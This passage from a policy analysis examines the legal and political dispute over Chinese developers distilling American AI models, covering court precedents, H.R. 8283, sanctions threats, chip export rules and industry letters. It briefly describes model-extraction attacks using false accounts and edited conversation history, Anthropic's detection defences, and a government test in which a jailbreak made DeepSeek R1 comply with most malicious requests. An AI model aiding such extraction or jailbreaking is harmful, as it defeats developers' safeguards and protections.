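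He says the claim would be stronger if distillers had obtained a model's full hidden reasoning, but that there is "no evidence" of this. That may be too dismissive. Anthropic alleged in February that Moonshot had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and that DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. DeepSeek's alleged method produces a plausible account, which may differ from the reasoning Claude actually used. Anthropic did not say whether Moonshot succeeded. If Anthropic could prove that it did, the trade-secret case would be much stronger than one based on ordinary answers.

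Sarah Tishler, a trade-secrets litigator, told the *New York Times* that it isn't clear whether distillation is illegal, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. She said some scholars think it violates the 2016 Act, but courts have not explicitly decided. Even Just Security, which advocates sanctions, calls the status of extracted outputs a "novel question". Sokhansanj mentions a recent lawsuit in which the plaintiff based a trade-secret claim on jailbreaking, but the parties settled before the court considered the merits.

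The most promising claim may be under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Breaking a website's terms generally does not violate it. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the law to cover users who enter a part of a system that is closed to them, but not those who use an open part for an improper purpose. Someone who signs up for Claude normally and then trains a model on its answers has therefore probably not broken this law.

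Someone who returns under another name after a ban is in a weaker legal position. In *United States v. Cuomo*, another appeals court upheld convictions of people who had used others' credentials to get protected records from a public state website. Anthropic says that when it bans a fraudulent account, a new one takes its place, and Sokhansanj thinks such evasion could bring civil or even criminal liability. The comparison with *Cuomo* is imperfect, because a reseller's newly created account differs from another person's credentials.

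As of late 2026, no American court appears to have ruled on whether distilling a competitor's commercial model is unlawful, so officials who call it theft are treating an open legal question as settled. China's commerce ministry also overstated its case when it said the accusation has no legal grounding, because the alleged deception could be unlawful even if training on the model's answers is not.

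### The same questions in China

The commerce ministry complained in September about "overlord clauses" in American user agreements, but Alibaba's 2023 licence for its Qwen models contained a very similar clause. It forbade anyone to use the models' output to improve another large language model. Alibaba has since dropped the ban for many Qwen models, and some of its later licences instead require developers who train on Qwen's output to credit Qwen when they release the result.

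DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that allows distillation, and its terms of use have expressly permitted customers to train other models on its output. Because it allows others to do much of what Anthropic accuses it of doing, it is less hypocritical than a company that forbids distillation of its own models. But this doesn't give DeepSeek a right to use other developers' output.

Chinese courts have also protected AI developers whose work was copied, mainly under unfair competition law. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, against the operator of the photo app B612. Douyin had trained a model that turned a user's picture into a cartoon, and B612's model had nearly the same structure and parameters. The court held that the law protected the competitive interest Douyin had gained by investing in its model, and that B612's operator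 had competed unfairly by using the model.

The court's reasoning resembles the American complaint about free-riding. But the court was dealing with a copied model, and a distiller copies only a model's answers, so the case would be a closer precedent for stolen weights.

A newer Chinese rule fits distillation better. The revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, forbids a business from using fraud or bypassing technical protections to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. It is unclear whether a model's answers still count as data that the developer "holds" once it has sent them to a customer. If they do, the false accounts that Anthropic describes would be hard to defend.

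Copyright would probably not help a developer any more in China than in the United States. The Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image in 2023, but it treated the person who wrote the prompts as the author, not the company that built the model.

If a competitor opened thousands of accounts under false names to collect answers from one of Alibaba's closed models, Alibaba would have a respectable claim in a Beijing court. Arguing that distillation is a neutral technique would not be enough to defeat it. The competitor might do better by challenging Alibaba's terms, since China's Civil Code lets courts strike out standard clauses that unreasonably restrict a customer's main rights. The commerce ministry makes a similar complaint about American user agreements, and it would need to show why their restrictions are unreasonable.

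### American companies that disagreed with Washington

Some of the best-known objections to Washington's approach came from American business. On 21 July, hours after Bessent talked of sanctions, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in an interview in Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) that distillation is "fundamental to intelligence" and that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use Chinese models. He also said companies should face consequences for violating contracts or privacy.

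Huang has an obvious interest in this. He argued in the same interview that free AI models are good for chip sales, and his company trains its own models on Chinese ones.

Three days later, 25 companies and organisations including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). They asked policymakers not to confuse distillation, "a widely used technique", with misappropriation. Google and OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic had not signed by 27 July, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By early August the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

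OpenAI could sign without withdrawing its accusations against DeepSeek because the letter makes the same exception as the White House memo. The signatories wrote that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns" and called for targeted legal and commercial remedies. The commerce ministry omitted this exception when it cited large American companies' views on distillation on 27 July. In CSET's translation, the ministry also says that some of these companies want Americans to be permitted to use Chinese open models. Huang had said so, but the letter doesn't mention China and presents open models as a foundation for American leadership.

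American industry's position was still close to Beijing's. Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that Xi had made a similar appeal for openness in Shanghai a week earlier.

The nearly 200 start-ups that the ministry also cited were worried about their costs. They wrote to Trump, Lutnick and Kratsios through a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association, after reports that the administration might ban Chinese open-weight models. Suhail Doshi, a founder and member of the group, predicted that a ban would put hundreds of companies out of business and leave the others paying Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. The start-ups' letters are good evidence that American companies depend on Chinese models.

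Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, came closest to disputing the accusation itself. The Next Web reported that he called distillation "a very small factor". This describes how much distillation helped but leaves open whether Chinese companies used false accounts.

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, criticised the administration for a different inconsistency, threatening sanctions over stolen AI while allowing sales of powerful chips to China, IIPLA reported. The start-ups wanted any restrictions to be narrow, and their association's director, Harry Godfrey, asked for "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer". A White House official dismissed the reports of a ban as "baseless speculation".

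## Whether the US measures amount to coercion or containment

Guo told Washington on 24 April to stop containing Chinese technology, and Xinhua's translators rendered this as "technological coercion". "Containment" fairly describes American chip controls, which restrict Chinese companies however they behave. It is a much poorer description of the measures against distillation, which in April were mostly protective. The clearest coercive threat came in July, and as of early December Washington does not appear to have sanctioned any company for distillation.

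### What the three words mean

Coercion threatens someone with harm unless they do what is demanded. Containment limits what someone can become, however they behave. Protection stops a specific injury and otherwise leaves the other party alone. With a burglar, for example, a lock is protection, the threat of prison is coercion, and forbidding his whole family to buy tools is containment.

Coercion isn't always wrong, since every law with a penalty relies on it. Whether it is objectionable depends on what the party making the threat demands and whether that party has the right to make it.

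The Associated Press reported that Representative Bill Huizenga, who sponsored the main bill against distillation, called the practice itself "Chinese economic coercion". Distillation is not coercion under these definitions, because a company that collects Claude's answers through false accounts may be cheating Anthropic, but it does not threaten anyone or make demands.

The useful questions about each American measure are what it does to Chinese companies, whether it depends on distillation, and whether a company could escape it by no longer distilling.

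| Measure | When | Depends on distillation? | Escape by stopping? | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing and technical defences | Begun by early April, stronger by October | Yes | Yes | Protection |
| State Department cable | Spring | Yes | Unclear | Diplomatic pressure |
| H.R. 8283 | Introduced 15 April, not law by mid-November | Yes | Partly | Coercion |
| Bessent's sanctions threat | July | Yes | Probably | Coercion |
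| Entity Listing of DeepSeek and others | Approved in 2025, then held back | Apparently not | No | Containment, if carried out |
| Order to federal civilian agencies | October | Covers Chinese AI products generally | No | Protection of the buyer |
| Sanctions over Google's trade secrets | 19 October | No | No | Punishment, and a warning to others |
| Licence rule on remote use of chips | In force from 19 November | No | No | Containment |

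When Guo spoke, the only measures against distillation were companies' own defences, a memo with a promise to explore penalties, and a bill that had passed one committee. The older chip controls were already in force.

### Information-sharing and technical defences

American companies had begun cooperating before the White House wrote its memo, which promised government help. According to Fudan University, Bloomberg reported in early April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum. Kyle Chan of Brookings compared finding unauthorised distillation among legitimate requests to "looking for needles in an enormous haystack", and thought cooperation between the companies could make it easier. In October, lawmakers from both parties proposed a bill that would produce federal guidance on the problem, according to CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would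 develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

The companies' own defences have been the most effective. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the measures that Anthropic announced in October. Anthropic stopped users from editing the history of a conversation, which made it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. It also built a system to detect bulk extraction, with a reported false-positive rate below 0.1%, and began charging for some malicious requests even when they returned nothing usable. Anthropic says these steps cut the amount of reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99%.

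The US measures seem to have hurt at least one company. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not done so by the 26th. The article cites a person familiar with the matter who partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. If the source is right, Z.AI had been relying on American models' answers, which would weaken Beijing's claim that the accusation is groundless.

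A measure can be protective even if it sets a company back by months. These defences withhold something the company had no permission to take, and a developer that never queried Claude loses nothing. Anthropic's older ban on customers in China is different because it shuts out companies that have done nothing wrong, but that ban is a private company's policy and did not result from the US government's memo.

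### The State Department cable

Fudan University's researchers, citing Reuters, say the cable instructing American diplomats to raise distillation with host governments named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The White House memo had named nobody, so the accusation in the cable was more specific than the one Washington had published.

The cable had no legal effect on the three companies, but they could still lose customers if foreign governments took the warning seriously. Whether the cable amounts to containment depends on what the diplomats asked those governments to do. Asking them to help shut down resellers of false accounts would be protective, while asking them to keep Chinese models out of their markets would be closer to containment. A company that stopped distilling might avoid new complaints, but it could not easily recover its reputation.

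### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, is the only measure here that sets out a full system of penalties for distillation. Huizenga and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, introduced it on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously a week later.

The text as introduced, U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), sets out these steps:

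1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, federal agencies decide which foreign companies have carried out "model extraction attacks" and which have supplied them with fraudulent accounts.
2. The State Department publishes a list of those that carried out or directed attacks in the past year.
3. By day 210, a committee votes on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, which would require a licence for exports to them.
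4. The president may also block the offenders' property in the United States and ban transactions with it.

The Entity List vote covers only attacks that happen after the agencies finish their assessment, so a company could avoid that step by stopping in time. This makes the vote a form of coercion with a clear and rather generous way out. If the agencies took the full 180 days, the first vote would cover about a month of conduct.

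Blocking property is harsher. The president could use it against any company the assessment identified, including one that had already stopped its attacks. The bill has no procedure for lifting the penalty, whereas existing export rules allow a company to apply for removal from the Entity List. The bill's public list covers attacks "in the past year", which suggests that a company should drop off eventually, but the drafters did not say so clearly.

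The definition of an attack is also broad. It covers extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model, if the person doing it gets round access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms that forbid training on the model's answers. A Chinese company that used its real name but broke an American company's terms of this kind would still count as an attacker, so the model's owner would partly decide what the US government could punish.

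*美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* ("US bill against AI model theft raises concerns and may hinder innovation") (何, 2026) reports this objection from Taiwan. The critics propose punishing only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, which would match the White House's description of the problem much better. They also want a public summary of the evidence for each accusation.

That second request matters because a company can escape penalties only if officials can tell whether it has stopped. Under the bill, they may infer its purpose from the volume and timing of requests, the use of coordinated accounts and the release dates of its models. They cannot publish an American company's confidential information without permission, so an innocent developer could face penalties without seeing the evidence. Since it had done nothing wrong, it also couldn't escape them by stopping.

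The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), a cost estimate of the version approved in committee, predicts that "very few additional people and entities would be affected". This counts against calling the bill containment of a whole industry. But the accused companies include several of China's best developers, so measures against only a few companies could still do the industry a lot of damage.

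In June, Huizenga tried to attach the bill to a larger one, with the Commerce Department running the assessment instead of the State Department (U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026)). The original bill had still not become law in mid-November, when the student article *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it.

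### Bessent's threat and the Entity List

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning in July is the clearest example of coercion. He wrote that Chinese companies could face sanctions and be added to the Entity List if they carried out "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks" that amounted to theft, IIPLA reported. The threat was conditional, so a company could reasonably infer that it would be safer if it stopped, although Bessent did not promise to forgive past conduct. Xinhua's phrase "technological coercion" therefore fits the July warning better than the US actions in April.

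The demand is hard to object to if it means only that companies should stop using false accounts. It is more questionable if "theft" includes any breach of an American company's terms, because American courts haven't settled whether distillation is theft.

Washington had not carried out the threat by 15 October, when Zhou wrote that no Chinese developer of open-weight models had been added to the Entity List over distillation. The sanctions of 19 October and the listings of late November were both for other reasons.

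In 2025, before the distillation dispute escalated, a US interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to a blacklist, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which relied on Reuters. The administration held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Officials' case against DeepSeek included allegations that it supported China's military and intelligence services, so the company could not have removed the threat of blacklisting merely by ending distillation.

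The delay is good evidence that Washington does not restrict Chinese technology whenever it can. An administration set on containment regardless of the consequences would have published a list that its own officials had already approved. But the delay also left the companies under a threat that could return whenever relations got worse.

The November listings covered seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Megaspeed. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), the Commerce Department cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, but did not claim that they had done so. The Business Times mentions a *New York Times* report that one of them, Speedmatrix, had operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Malaysian data centre. Alibaba, which Anthropic accuses of the largest distillation campaign,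 may therefore lose computing power through a measure unrelated to distillation.

### Sanctions over Google's trade secrets

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. His case involved AI and the theft of trade secrets, so these sanctions are the easiest to mistake for sanctions against distillation.

A jury had convicted Ding in January of stealing AI secrets from Google while secretly working with two companies in China. A judge threw out the economic espionage counts, a decision the Justice Department is appealing, and Ding received a one-year prison sentence. The sanctioned companies are Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which Ding founded; MiraclePlus, a start-up programme that had invested in it; and three others linked to MiraclePlus, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied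 to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

The legal basis was the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (PAIPA). Foley's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft* explains that the law covers foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens national security or the economy. The president must impose at least five of twelve penalties, which include blocking the target's property, adding it to the Entity List and banning American investment in it. The US first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian broker of hacking tools and two linked targets.

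The penalties are for past conduct, so Zhisuan could not have avoided them by stopping in October. They also serve as a warning to other companies not to benefit from stolen secrets, which makes them coercive in the same way as criminal law. The warning extends to investors, since MiraclePlus was one.

PAIPA would be harder to use against Moonshot or Alibaba, because officials would have to identify a trade secret that the company took, and Claude's ordinary answers probably don't contain one. The most important legal effect of H.R. 8283 is probably that it avoids this difficulty by defining the offence by how a company got access.

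### Federal purchasing

In October, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. Because the order covers all Chinese AI products, a Chinese developer can't avoid it by changing how it trains its models.

A government can still have good reasons to exclude some suppliers. Officials may worry about leaked data or hidden weaknesses in software whose developers answer to Beijing, and banning that software from their own offices is a proportionate response. The order protects the government as a buyer but does little to limit the growth of Chinese companies, since they can sell to almost everyone else.

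Two proposals would go further. According to Zhou, the China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying restricted Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's proposed defence bill would bar the Department of Defense from using models associated with ten Chinese companies. The ten include Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and 01.AI, which neither Anthropic nor the September advisory accused of distillation.

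Section 1651 would also cover models substantially derived from restricted ones, including by distillation, which could affect American products. Nvidia used Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the main reasoning teacher for a recent Nemotron model, and if that counts as substantial derivation, the Pentagon could not use the Nemotron model. The proposal addresses the influence of Chinese models on American ones through distillation, whereas the April complaint was about Chinese developers distilling American models.

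### Remote access to chips

The November rule closes a gap in the chip controls. Chinese companies that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them abroad. Since 19 November, the Commerce Department has required licences for advanced American chips in overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

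Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. The rule could also delay Z.AI's GLM-5.5 until 2027. These forecasts come from unnamed people, and the companies have an interest in making the rule look harsh. Chinese developers will also adapt. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that it says can match models three or four times the size.

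The rule is containment in the sense defined above, because it limits how much computing a Chinese developer can use, whether or not the developer distils. Moolenaar said it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He also gave a protective reason, that it would keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands", but the rule applies regardless of a company's intentions.

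Congress was close to going further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other two would restrict sales of chipmaking machines and require companies to track exported chips. None had become law. H.R. 8283 was not among the three, so Congress was closer to tightening containment than to punishing distillation.

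### Whether missing safeguards justify the measures

Washington defends its policy partly by arguing that distilled models can lack the original's safeguards. Published tests indicate that at least some Chinese models have had weak safeguards. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

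That is a very large difference, but it is weak evidence about the effect of distillation. The tests did not separate the effect of training on another model's answers from DeepSeek's other choices, such as its effort on safety training. The model dates from May 2025, so the result may not hold for current ones. The tester also belongs to the department that runs the chip controls. A better comparison would include models from a Chinese developer that avoided distillation, possibly ByteDance, whose founder reportedly banned it. If those models proved equally easy to misuse, distillation would probably not be the main cause.

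Chinese developers must test their models before releasing them to the public. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, explains that under a 2023 regulation they have to ask a model thousands of questions on sensitive political and social topics, and at least 90% of the answers must be "correct". The topics range from inciting people to subvert the state to age discrimination. A model could pass this test and still help with a cyberattack.

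The regulation also helps explain the political slant Kratsios complained about when he wrote that distillation lets foreign developers undo "ideologically neutral" training. A Chinese company has to make its public models follow Beijing's line whether or not it distilled Claude.

None of the measures depends on whether a model has safeguards, which is a bigger problem for the safety argument. H.R. 8283 would treat a company that distilled Claude as an attacker even if it then trained its model to refuse every dangerous request, but not a company that released a dangerous model without distilling anything. If safety were the main aim, Washington would offer relief to developers that passed independent safety tests, and no measure does this. The military argument fits the chip controls better, because computing power is useful to an army regardless of a model's safeguards.

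### How well each word fits

The argument that the US measures are "protection" is strongest for the policy announced in April, which gave honest developers little to fear. Three of the memo's four commitments concerned warnings, coordination and defences, and companies need no justification for blocking customers who use false names. Seven months later, the US government had apparently still imposed no penalty for distillation, and it had shelved an approved listing of DeepSeek.

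Bessent's threat and the penalties in H.R. 8283 amount to coercion. Beijing's best argument against them is that the demand is unclear. A company can stop using false accounts, but it can't be sure of obeying a rule that depends on each American developer's terms and on evidence it may never see. The critics' narrower definition would remove most of this objection. The threat would still be coercive, but most governments could accept the demand.

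Beijing can cite American supporters of these measures as evidence of "containment". FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, endorsed H.R. 8283 partly because it would stop China from using distillation to get round chip controls. Hansen wanted to buy the United States more time in the AI race. In July, Anthropic called for tighter export controls and said that Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). On 22 April, a House committee approved both H.R. 8283 and a bill to limit China's access to chipmaking equipment. Two days later, Guo had some reason to treat the accusation as part of a larger effort to keep China behind.

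These statements show that distillation has become an argument for containment, but that does not prove that measures against distillation are themselves containment. A consistent policy of containment would also block sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell, but Washington still allows them case by case.

ByteDance shows the difference between coercion and containment most clearly. Neither Anthropic nor the US government has named it as a distiller, so Bessent's threat does not apply to it and better defences around Claude should not affect it. The November chip rule still restricts the computing power it can rent abroad, and ByteDance could not get that restriction lifted by stopping any of its practices.
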